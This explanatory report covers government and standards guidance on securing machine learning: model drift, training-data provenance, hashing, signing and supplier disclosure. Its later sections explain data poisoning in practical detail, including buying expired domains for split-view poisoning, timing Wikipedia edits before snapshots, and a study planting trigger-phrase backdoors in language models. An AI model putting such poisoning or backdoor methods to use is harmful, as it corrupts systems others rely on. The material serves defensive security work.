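# Government guidance on secure machine learning development: model drift, training data and supplier disclosure

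## What the guidance is, who issues it and whom it binds

Since November 2023, national cyber security agencies and standards bodies have published documents on how to build, buy and run machine learning systems securely. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Much of the guidance is ordinary software security, such as limiting access, installing updates and keeping logs. The rest concerns weaknesses that enter through the data. Organisations that follow the guidance monitor their deployed models for drift (a growing mismatch between a model and the conditions it works in), keep their training data traceable and intact, and find out from their suppliers what their systems contain. Nearly all of the guidance is voluntary unless a contract, procurement rule or law makes it binding.

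### How a fraud-scoring model goes wrong

Suppose a public agency that pays housing benefit buys a model to score claims for fraud. The supplier trained it on several years of old claims, which investigators had labelled honest or fraudulent. The model gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1, and staff investigate those above 0.8. If the model treats four claims paid into one bank account as suspicious, it learned to do so from the old claims, because nobody at the supplier wrote that rule.

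*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, issued by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), states that "training data defines system behaviour". A simple model for scoring claims shows why. It multiplies each fact about a claim (the amount, the age of the bank account, the number of earlier claims) by a number called a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Training starts with arbitrary weights. The training program scores past claims, measures how far the scores are from the investigators' verdicts, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. A large language model has billions of weights and a much more complicated formula, but is trained in much the same way. Someone who can alter the past claims used in training can therefore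 alter the scores without touching the supplier's code.

A fraud ring might slip a few hundred invented claims into the supplier's training set before the sale, all labelled "honest" and all carrying the same unusual employer code. The model would then learn to lower the score of any claim with that code, so fraudulent claims that carry it would pass. This counts as data poisoning under *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), because an attacker has introduced malicious data into a training set to compromise what the system does. The agency's acceptance test would very likely find nothing, because ordinary claims do not carry the code and the model scores them as well as before.

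Drift can occur without an attack. Data drift is a change in P(*x*), the distribution of the inputs *x* that the model receives. For example, a year after the purchase the agency moves from paper forms to a phone app, claimants fill in the fields differently, and the inputs stop resembling the claims in the training set. Concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the chance of each correct answer *y* given the same input. This happens if the form stays the same but fraudsters change their methods, so that a claim which was almost certainly honest two years ago is now probably false. The agency can see *x* as soon as a claim arrives, but it learns *y* only when an investigation closes, perhaps months later, and never learns it for claims that nobody investigates.

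Drift in a fraud detector is a security problem as well as a quality problem, because a detector that has drifted lets through claims that the agency bought it to stop. Drift can also be hard to distinguish from poisoning. If the supplier retrains the model every month on recent claims, a patient attacker can poison it a little at a time, and to the agency the falling accuracy looks like drift. ETSI lists both data drift and data poisoning as possible causes of the unexpected behaviour that an organisation should look for in its logs.

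The supplier may have built little of the system itself. It may have taken a model from a public repository, adapted it using old claims and packaged it with other people's software. If researchers then find poisoned records in a dataset used to train that public model, the agency cannot tell whether it is affected unless the supplier has disclosed what it used. NCSC and CISA observe that users usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge such risks. They also warn that a third-party model file can contain a program that runs when somebody loads the file, so buyers should treat it as untrusted code.

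### Hashes, signatures and lists of components

The cryptographic hash is one of several tools that recur throughout the guidance. It is a short code computed from a file, and the most common kind is 64 characters long. Changing one claim in a file of ten million produces a completely different code. The supplier publishes the hash of the model it tested, and the agency computes the hash of the model it received. If the two match, the agency knows only that it has the same file. If somebody poisoned the model before the supplier computed the hash, the hashes will still match. An attacker who can replace the file on the supplier's website can often replace the hash published next to it.

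A digital signature protects against a replaced hash. The supplier signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can swap the file but cannot sign the new one. The signature shows who approved the file and that it has not changed since. To judge whether the signer had good reason to approve it, the agency also needs provenance, the record of where the data and the model came from and what people did to them.

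A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and makers. When a flaw in a component becomes public, the software's owner searches the list for that component. An SBOM for AI also lists models, datasets and their properties. For the fraud model, it would let the agency look up the public model with the poisoned dataset, provided the supplier knew that model's origins and recorded them.

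### The six main documents

The series began with the 2023 joint guidelines, the source of the remark about training data. CISA counted 23 organisations behind them, from agencies in the United States and the UK to Nigeria's information technology agency and Chile's government incident response team. Seventeen companies and research institutions contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the largest of the developers the advice is meant for. NCSC and CISA divide the advice into four stages of a system's life: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. They write mainly for "providers", meaning organisations that offer AI systems, whether they built them from scratch or on top of somebody else's model. The guidelines cover all machine learning, including both the fraud model and the most advanced chatbots.

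The guidelines have no legal force and hardly read like requirements. Each piece of advice describes a well-run organisation in the second person and the present tense ("You document the creation, operation, and life cycle management of any models..."), which an auditor would struggle to test. The guidelines' lasting contribution is NCSC and CISA's view that the provider of a component should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain, because users cannot see inside what they buy. Where the provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

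On 31 January 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary code that turned the advice into numbered provisions under 13 principles. DSIT reports in the Code that 80% of respondents to a consultation in the summer of 2024 endorsed the plan, and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The department presents the Code as an addendum to its code for software in general. It intended from the start for the text to become an international standard, so it wrote the provisions in the language of standards.

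The data security sheet, "AI Data Security", followed in May 2025. The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI issued it with the Australian, New Zealand and UK agencies. It is narrower than the Code and more relevant to this report because it deals only with the data that goes into AI systems. It groups the risks under the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. The agencies wrote it for organisations that use AI, especially US federal bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It is advice and creates no duties of its own.

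The European standard, EN 304 223, is the most formal of the six. In the blog post *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, DSIT official Issy Hall explains that the 2023 joint guidelines fed into the UK Code, the Code became an ETSI technical specification, and the specification then became a European standard. In that last step, national standards organisations comment on the text and vote. ETSI published the specification in April 2025 and adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. The standard keeps the Code's 13 principles and five phases. Nine of the principles concern what happens before a system goes into service: four on secure design and five on secure development. Of the rest, one covers deployment, two cover maintenance and one covers end of life. Drift comes up in one of the two maintenance principles.

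EN 304 223 is a European standard, not a law, and companies in the EU may ignore it. Its adoption does create obligations for standards bodies. Under the timetable in the document, they had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. ETSI cites the EU's AI Act mainly to show how the roles it defines correspond to those in the Act. It does not present EN 304 223 as a harmonised standard, the kind that can give a company a legal presumption of compliance.

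On the web page that carries the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the UK government promised to update the Code to mirror the ETSI text, but no revised version appears to have come out by October 2026. In January 2026 the trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update would come soon. In May the government's page still listed only the original publication of January 2025. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in June that the Code and the standard both exist and that work continued on a method for assessing conformity with the standard. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Cybercrime* (2026), did not mention revising the Code. The cyber security team responsible for the Code moved in July to the new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according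 to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026).

The delay matters less than a buyer might expect, because the Code and the standard are nearly identical word for word through the first nine principles. One difference is that ETSI extended the definition of the organisation that runs a system to cover its "ongoing maintenance", which is when drift shows up. The Code's definition leaves this out.

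In March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies from seven partner countries reissued the 2026 supply chain guidance, "Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations". It is for organisations that assemble or run systems from parts they did not make, such as the benefits agency and, very likely, its supplier. The cyber agencies of the G7 countries published the G7 list, "Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements", in May 2026. It sets out the minimum that an SBOM for AI should contain, and is for suppliers who write SBOMs and buyers who read them. Neither document is binding, because the G7 cannot make law and the Australian agency's guidance to industry is advice.

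Besides these six publications, there are two from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before the series began. The framework is a voluntary method for organisations of any kind. It has four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) and covers bias, privacy and safety as well as security. ETSI lists it among the works that may help readers but are not required for conformance.

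Special Publication 800-218A, published in July 2024, is much closer to a developer's daily work. It is a profile of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a catalogue of practices for writing software safely that the 2023 joint guidelines also follow closely. The profile adds what the development of generative AI and other large general-purpose models requires, including a practice for confirming the integrity of training data before use. NIST addressed it to those who produce models, those who build systems on them and those who acquire the systems. A simple fraud scorer falls outside its title, though most of the practices would suit it. NIST wrote the profile under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not withdraw the profile, and following it remains voluntary unless a contract requires it.

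### Developers, system operators and data custodians

In their 2023 guidance, NCSC and CISA divided responsibility between a provider and a user, but acknowledged that this arrangement was becoming uncommon because providers increasingly build on other firms' models, data and services. The UK Code and the European standard distinguish more parties and state which are mainly responsible for each principle.

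A developer is whoever creates or adapts a model or an AI system. A system operator is whoever embeds, deploys or maintains a system in its own infrastructure, or a business that does this for others under contract. A data custodian controls permissions for the data a system uses and is responsible for the data's integrity. DSIT added this role after the 2024 consultation. A system can have several data custodians, since some of its data may come from the organisation that runs it and some from public databases.

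One body can hold more than one of these roles. The benefits agency is a system operator from the day it connects the fraud model. It is also the data custodian for its own claims, and if it sent old claims to the supplier for training, that role also covers the model's development. The supplier is the developer, and if it also hosts the model and runs it for the agency, it is a system operator too.

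If the agency's own data team adjusts the model using last year's claims, the agency becomes a developer, because adapting a model is enough to qualify. It must then meet the developer's duties to document and test the model, even though it bought the model. ETSI notes a similar effect under the AI Act, where an operator that changes a system can become a "provider", the role with heavier obligations.

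The definitions have gaps. In the Code, the UK government treats a firm that sells models without developing or deploying them as probably out of scope, and leaves it to the general software and governance codes. An agency that buys through a reseller therefore has a contract with a company to which the Code assigns no role, and the developer is not a party to that contract. The definitions also leave out some of the people a system affects. "End-users" are those who use a system, here the agency's staff. "Affected entities" are defined as individuals and technologies *not* directly affected by a system or its decisions. A claimant who loses a month's rent because of a bad score fits neither definition. This is presumably a drafting slip, but it carried over from the Code into the European standard.

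### "Shall" and "should"

Standards use certain verbs with fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet if it claims to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation may decline and still conform. "May" and "can" express permission or possibility. ETSI does not allow its authors to use "must" except in quotations. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement for the voluntary Code. Adopting the Code is optional, but an organisation that says it has adopted it has to do everything marked "shall".

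How much the guidance demands on drift, data and disclosure depends largely on the choice of verb. ETSI's European standard requires system operators to log what the system and its users do. It says only that they "should" analyse those logs for drift or poisoning, so an operator can conform fully without ever checking them for drift.

Disclosure has the same gap. Developers "shall" keep an audit trail of a system's design and release hashes for the model components they pass on, but they "should" make the documentation available to downstream system operators. The standard therefore requires the documentation to exist but does not, on its own, entitle the buyer to see it.

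A contract that says only "the supplier shall comply with EN 304 223" therefore entitles the agency to the hashes, but not to the drift analysis or the training data records. To get those, the agency has to name the relevant provisions in the contract and make them obligatory.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

A contract is the most direct way to make guidance binding. Once the agency and the supplier have signed a contract that includes a provision from the guidance, failing to perform that provision is a breach, whatever the status of the document it came from. Hall lists supplier requirements and procurement among the intended uses of the European standard. Businesses can also pass such obligations down their supply chains. DSIT reports that more than 140 British businesses have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to requiring Cyber Essentials,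 a certificate of basic security, across their supply chains. Signing the pledge is voluntary, but the signatories' suppliers then need the certificate to do business with them.

A government can also bind suppliers through a procurement rule, which tells its buyers to put a given clause into every contract of a certain type. The rule affects products sold to other customers too, because suppliers seldom build a separate version to a lower standard for them. Its effect depends on buyers checking compliance and on later governments keeping the rule. The United States has gone furthest with this approach, through its federal contracts.

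Legislation binds even suppliers who never sell to the state, and one ETSI security standard has already become the basis for legal requirements. EN 303 645, which covers internet-connected consumer devices, grew out of a voluntary British code, as EN 304 223 did. Since 4 March 2026, manufacturers selling such devices in Australia have had to meet mandatory requirements based on the standard, according to *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026), an article in the trade magazine IDM. EN 304 223 could plausibly become law somewhere too, though the precedent is weak evidence of when. A ban on shipping cameras with a universal default password is also much easier to enforce than a rule about the provenance of training data.

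British law has so far addressed AI security indirectly. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament in autumn 2026, does not specifically cover AI companies. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Cybersecurity* (2026) records an answer by a government minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, that an organisation the bill does cover, such as a hospital, will have to take proportionate steps to manage the risks to the AI systems it uses. The duty therefore falls on the system's operator, which has to get what it needs from the developer by contract. In October the government said it would explore stronger provisions. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, but the government had not settled the details.

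### "Super intelligence" in American documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts. The order does not require agencies to change earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents, according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The AI Risk Management Framework and the 2025 data security sheet can therefore keep their titles, but newer US publications on the same subjects may use the new terms.

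Some bodies also have new names. ExecutiveGov reported that by October NIST's centre for AI standards had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA had a Super Intelligence Security Center. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" side by side on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy, and California has told its agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". A search for current federal guidance therefore has to include both terms.

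The scope of the guidance has not changed. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* points out that the order's term covers the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, such as a model that scores housing benefit claims. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

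## Recording where training data came from and keeping it intact

Under the guidance, developers should record where each batch of training data came from and what anyone did to it. Before training, they should confirm that the data still match the record.

*AI Data Security* (2025), published by the NSA and five other agencies, recommends ten practices. Three of them record where data came from and check that it is intact. These are tracking provenance, verifying integrity with hashes, and signing the data and every revision. Six more are ordinary security applied to data. Organisations should process data on trusted infrastructure, classify it by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly, encrypt it, keep it on certified storage devices, use privacy techniques such as masking where computing resources allow, and reassess the risks regularly. The remaining practice is secure deletion,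 which is hard to combine with a permanent record of provenance.

### From the source to a signed copy

The agencies advise using authoritative data sources as far as possible. For the fraud model, the benefits agency's own closed claims are the safest choice, because a known data custodian has controlled them throughout. A public dataset of labelled claims is riskier. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's edition of the 2026 supply chain guidance, recommends putting outside data on isolated machines and moving it to internal systems only after it passes basic security tests.

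In provision 5.2.4-2 of the European standard, ETSI says that when training data comes from public sources, developers "shall" document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI's reason is that poisoned data will probably be discovered only after training, if at all. By then, only the developer's documentation can show whether the model was trained on that data.

Provision 5.2.4-2.1 lists what the notes should contain "at a minimum": the source, such as the web address of a scraped page, and the date and time of collection. Because this is only a recommendation (a "should"), a supplier could arguably conform without giving an address or date, for example by writing "we downloaded labelled benefit claims from a university and used them to train the scoring model".

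Both provisions leave out private data, such as the agency's own claims. For that data, the buyer can rely on two broader requirements. Developers "shall" keep an audit trail that covers datasets. Developers, operators and data custodians "shall" also have ways to track and authenticate their assets and control versions. For a fraud detector, ETSI's implementation guide of May 2025 suggests logging the origin of the data and every preprocessing step. For purchased datasets, it also suggests recording the seller's contact details and a link to the documentation. The log needs protection too, because an attacker who can edit it can hide where a bad file came from.

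When the data arrives, the developer hashes it, compares the result with the source's hash if one is published, and then signs the data. The NSA and its partners recommend signature methods that can withstand attack by a quantum computer. Training data may stay in use for many years, and anyone who could forge an old signature could pass off altered data as the original.

A single hash over ten million claims reveals that something changed but not what. A hash tree, usually called a Merkle tree, solves this. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on protecting a dataset of sound recordings, gives each recording a "leaf":

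leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the recording ‖ hash of its features)

SHA-256 is a common hash function, ‖ means "joined end to end", and the features are the numbers that the model learns from. A program hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. Changing a single label changes its leaf and every hash above it, including the root, so the developer only has to sign the root. Proving that a particular record belongs to the dataset takes about log₂ *N* further hashes, where *N* is the number of records, or 24 for ten million claims.

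### Storing the data and logging changes

Once data is received, the agencies want it stored in a signed, append-only database where feasible. Users can add entries to such a database but cannot edit or remove them. A common way to enforce this is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry, so that changing an old entry breaks the link to everything after it. An engineer who permanently changes the data, for example by removing duplicates, adds and signs a new entry containing the changed version and a description of the change. For the logs of critical systems, ETSI suggests storage hardware that can write each item only once.

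According to the NSA, such a ledger helps ensure that no single party can manipulate the data undetected, but this requires somebody outside the supplier to hold a copy of the latest hash. A supplier that runs the ledger alone and holds all the signing keys could rebuild it from the first entry, with any dates it liked. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests publishing the root in an append-only log. It would be simpler for the supplier to send the benefits agency the latest hash every month. The hash would reveal nothing about the data, but the supplier could no longer change earlier months' entries unnoticed.

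Access control limits who can make changes. ETSI requires developers to keep training data that is not publicly available inside their training and development environments. People with legitimate access are also a risk. Gan and Ghodsi, two researchers at Purdue University, cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If each engineer has a separate signing key, an insider can still make a harmful change, but it can be traced to them unless they steal a colleague's key.

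### The check before each training run

Developers should verify the database's certificate every time they open the database for a training run. A certificate is a file in which a trusted authority confirms who owns a public key. If the check fails, the NSA and its partners say developers should stop training and audit the whole database for modifications.

The instruction leaves the details to the developer. A valid certificate shows only whose key it is. To detect altered data, the training program must also check the signature and recompute the hashes. The check can fail for harmless reasons, such as an expired certificate, and an engineer with a deadline will be tempted to switch it off. Software that stops training automatically when the check fails is safer. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if the root is wrong. A buyer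 can test this quite easily by asking the supplier to change one label in a copy of the dataset and start a training run.

Rehashing a large dataset to authenticate it before every run takes time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves this work to the graphics processors that do the training. In tests on 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts, authentication with ordinary hashing on the main processor took 41% of the time needed to load and prepare the images and 76% for the texts. Sentry reduced this to 13% for the images and 5% for the texts.

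Sentry uses a hash that works by addition. If *A* and *B* are sets of records with nothing in common, then

hash(*A*) + hash(*B*) = hash(*A* and *B* together)

Sentry adds up the hashes of the records, so their order does not matter. This suits training programs, which shuffle their data. A developer can also subtract a deleted record's hash instead of hashing everything again. However, Sentry can compare the total with the signed value only after the first full pass through the data. By then the model has already trained on the data, so the developer would have to discard that training if the two don't match. Contrary to the agencies' advice, Sentry also uses ECDSA signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge.

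### Tracing a compromised source

The supplier of the fraud model might keep a manifest, or list of dataset entries, like this one. The details are invented, and each hash is shortened to six characters.

| Entry | Source | Obtained or made (2026) | Hash | Signer | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benefits agency, closed claims | 3 February, 10:15 | 7c41e9 | Agency's data custodian | None |
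| 2 | University website, labelled claims | 11 February, 09:30 | 5de813 | Engineer A | None |
| 3 | Entries 1 and 2 | 12 February, 16:40 | e93a07 | Engineer A | Merged, duplicates removed |
| 4 | University website, labelled claims | 4 May, 11:05 | a6720d | Engineer B | None |
| 5 | Entries 1 and 4 | 6 May, 14:20 | 18bc5f | Engineer B | Merged, duplicates removed |

The manifest does not mention models, so the supplier also needs a record of each training run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) says such a record could hold the hashes of the datasets, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, the start and end times, and the hash of the finished model. The developer signs these details together, which ties them to one model file. In this example, the run records show that version 1.0 of the fraud model was trained on entry 1, version 1.1 on entry 3 and version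 2.0 on entry 5.

In August the university announces that an intruder controlled its download page from 20 April to 12 May and added false claims labelled "honest". The supplier searches the manifest for the university's address and finds entries 2 and 4. Entry 2 dates from February, before the break-in, but entry 4 dates from 4 May. Entry 4 went into entry 5, which was used to train version 2.0. If the university can supply the hash of the altered file, the supplier can compare it with a6720d to be certain whether it downloaded that file.

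So version 2.0 is suspect, version 1.1 used an earlier copy, and version 1.0 never used the university's data. The agency can go back to version 1.1 while the supplier retrains. If the agency has adapted version 2.0 using its own claims, the adapted model is suspect too, and the agency can identify it only if it kept a similar record. If the university later finds that the break-in began in January, the supplier can repeat the search in minutes and withdraw version 1.1 as well.

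Without the dates, the supplier could not tell the two downloads apart, and the agency would have to return to version 1.0. A supplier that met only the "shall" requirement in the European standard could easily lack those dates. Without the sources, the supplier could not answer the question at all.

### What a matching hash leaves open

Entry 4 would have passed every check in the procedure. The supplier hashed the file on arrival, an authorised engineer signed it, and the hash still matched on the day of training. But the intruder had altered the file before the supplier hashed it, and a hash can only detect later changes. NCSC-NZ and its partners give the same warning about published datasets.

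C2PA develops Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from and how it has changed. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* says that the hash in a dataset's credential can verify that a poisoning attack has not modified the data. This is true only for attacks that happen after the credential is created. If the data was poisoned earlier, the credential certifies the poisoned version. Gan and Ghodsi are more careful and state that Sentry assumes secure providers and secure signing.

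The signature on entry 4 did not help either, because Engineer B signed the altered file in good faith. A dishonest engineer could relabel a thousand claims and sign the change, and the signature would still be valid, though it would give investigators someone to question.

A manifest also cannot show what was left out of it. If the supplier trained on a sixth dataset and never recorded it, the first five entries would still verify. The training record in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a set of signed claims, so a buyer still has to trust whoever signed them. Researchers are working on stronger evidence. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement cryptographically without revealing the information behind it, to show that an answer came from a model tied to an approved dataset. This would suit a supplier with confidential data, but somebody still has to approve the dataset,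 and the proof does not show whether that approval was justified.

### Records for web-scale data

Many large datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who trains on one must download the contents themselves. For these datasets, the NSA and its partners want the publisher to attach a hash to every item and the user to discard any item that no longer matches its hash. This protects against someone taking over an old web address and replacing its contents. It also discards pages with harmless edits, such as spelling corrections, so the dataset shrinks over time.

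Data that a crawler collects directly from the web has no earlier version to compare with. The crawler can hash what it receives so that later changes can be detected. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to vet such data avoid it until better trust infrastructure exists.

Hashes need little storage. Sentry uses 64-byte hashes, so hashes for two billion items would fill 128 gigabytes, which is small compared with the items themselves. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashes and source labels added 5% to 6.5% to the storage their datasets needed. Their items were tiny, so the percentage should be lower for larger items. Their timing results are weaker evidence for web-scale use, because their largest dataset had only 50,000 items.

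*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Data Provenance Initiative found ambiguous or missing metadata across widely used training datasets. The paper cautions that a language model used to work out where such data came from may invent an origin or confirm what the researcher already believed. Such a guess would be of little use in tracing a poisoned source.

The prospects are better for new datasets. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), finds that researchers are moving from logs that anyone with access can edit to records that others can verify cryptographically. One system it covers, LIFEDATA, uses the version-control tools Git and DVC to track each dataset along with its labels and the people who assigned them. Tracking labels matters for the fraud model because its labels are investigators' verdicts, which can change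 on appeal. In March 2026, however, NCSC-NZ and its partners said that tools for showing every change to a dataset since its creation were still under development.

### Deletion and disposal

An append-only store is meant to keep everything, but data protection law often requires deletion. The NSA and its partners acknowledge the problem briefly, saying that older material that is no longer relevant may need to be deleted. They do not explain how to delete it from an append-only database.

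The most detailed answer so far comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. In July 2026 it adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is an append-only ledger with copies held by many parties. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, organisations must erase personal data once it has served its purpose and any required retention period has ended. The board says technical impossibility does not excuse them from this duty. An organisation that did not plan for deletion may have to delete the entire chain.

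Parts of the guidance do not apply to a ledger that one organisation runs for itself, as the fraud model's supplier might. The EDPB says the protective measures in the guidance could still be useful for such a ledger, and the duty to erase still applies.

The board mainly advises keeping personal data off the ledger and storing only a proof that the data existed. An ordinary hash is generally not enough on a public blockchain. A computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit claim numbers in minutes and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. The claims stay in a normal database, and the ledger holds the keyed hashes. To erase a claim, the supplier deletes it along with its key, and what remains on the ledger should no longer be linkable to anyone. Each claim needs its own key so that the supplier can erase it individually.

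A hash tree can still be used after such a deletion. The erased claim's leaf stays in place as a meaningless number, so the root still verifies and the supplier can still check all the other claims. But the supplier can no longer show what the erased claim contained, so it cannot rule out that the claim was one of the poisoned ones.

The manifest may itself contain personal data, such as the address of somebody's blog that was scraped. The EDPB also counts a public key as personal data if it can identify the person who uses it, and the data security sheet recommends that every engineer sign their own changes. A permanent ledger of signatures therefore also records what each employee did.

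For data scraped from the web, the EU's advice partly supports the European standard. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft that covers private companies, recommends using reliable sources, keeping an inventory of the data and timestamping what the scraper collects. It also recommends deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. A developer can keep a record of the data and still delete the personal data by storing each page's address, collection time and keyed hash and deleting the text. If someone later reports that a page was poisoned, the developer can compare hashes to check whether it collected the poisoned version, but only if somebody else saved that version and the developer still has the key.

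Deleting the data does not remove what a model learned from it. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that the draft acknowledges this but complains that the draft's requirements do not always reflect it. In the example, deleting entry 4 would leave version 2.0 as compromised as before.

When a system goes out of use, the European standard requires the developer or operator to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Under ETSI's guide, the custodian approves each deletion. For drives that will be reused or retired, the NSA and its partners list overwriting, block erasure and cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data. These methods clear whole drives. To find one claimant's record in five versions of a dataset, the supplier can use the manifest, which shows which later entries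 came from which earlier ones. The supplier should keep the manifest, with as little personal data in it as possible, until the last model trained on the data is out of service.

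## Checking training data for poisoning and poor quality

A matching hash cannot show that the data was sound to begin with, so the guidance also calls for developers to check the data itself for deliberate poisoning and ordinary mistakes. NSA and its partners admit that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering web-scale data, and call the task "a best-effort endeavor".

### How outsiders can poison web data

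The data security sheet covers curated lists of web addresses, snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, and uncurated web crawls. An attacker can poison all three without breaking into anything.

LAION-400M is a curated list of the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images. Some of the domain names in those addresses expire. Whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address, while the caption on the list stays the same. The agencies call this split-view poisoning, because the developer downloads a different picture from the one the curator saw. They say buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000 and sometimes only $60.

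Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated these prices in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* by checking which domains in ten popular datasets had expired in 2022 and what they would have cost in 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or of a similar dataset, COYO-700M (about 75,000 images). It is less clear how much $1,000 would have bought, because the paper's text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset, but the minimums in its table start at 0.01%.

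Some attacks need to poison even less than 0.01% of the data. The researchers picked images whose captions contained a word such as "apple", replaced 1,000 of them in their own copy of LAION-400M with one unrelated picture, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. They wanted the model to label that picture an apple, and succeeded with six of the ten words they tried. In a similar test, they got an indecency filter to reject nine out of ten harmless pictures. Each attempt poisoned about 0.00025% of the dataset, so the agencies are right to call such poisoning effective, at least for image models.

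These figures describe the datasets as they were in 2022 and 2023. Hashes have since been published for six of the ten, though developers can choose not to check them. Checking an old dataset can mean discarding most of it. Only 1.1 million of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018 still matched their original hashes in 2023. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection, and that three more had come out without hashes after they first published their findings.

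Wikipedia is the sheet's example of a snapshot. It publishes a copy of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, which takes most of a day, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An attacker who edits the article just before then gets the edit into the published copy, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site soon afterwards.

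The agencies overstate the evidence when they report that industry analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues calculated from past editing records, without editing any articles, that about 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would survive into the snapshot. To poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit every article, and the researchers expected editing limits and bans to prevent that. A small attack is more plausible, since getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,850 edits at a 6.5% survival rate. Many smaller editions of Wikipedia are easier targets, with estimated survival rates of up to 25.3%.

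The agencies recommend that sites copy their articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back until volunteers have reviewed recent edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

An uncurated crawl has no volunteers to remove bad edits, so an attacker can publish a page and wait for a crawler to collect it.

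There is little public evidence of how often training data is poisoned. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of split-view poisoning and found none. NCSC-NZ and its partners wrote in 2026 that joint reporting had confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data, but the report they link to, the data security sheet, describes no cases. They also mention unnamed research from 2025 that found several victims.

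### How few documents an attacker needs

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that contradicted the idea that larger models are safer from poisoning. Larger models had seemed safer because they train on more data, and until 2025 researchers usually expressed the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data.

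Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to give each model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The model would write normally until it met a trigger phrase and then produce gibberish. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount per parameter.

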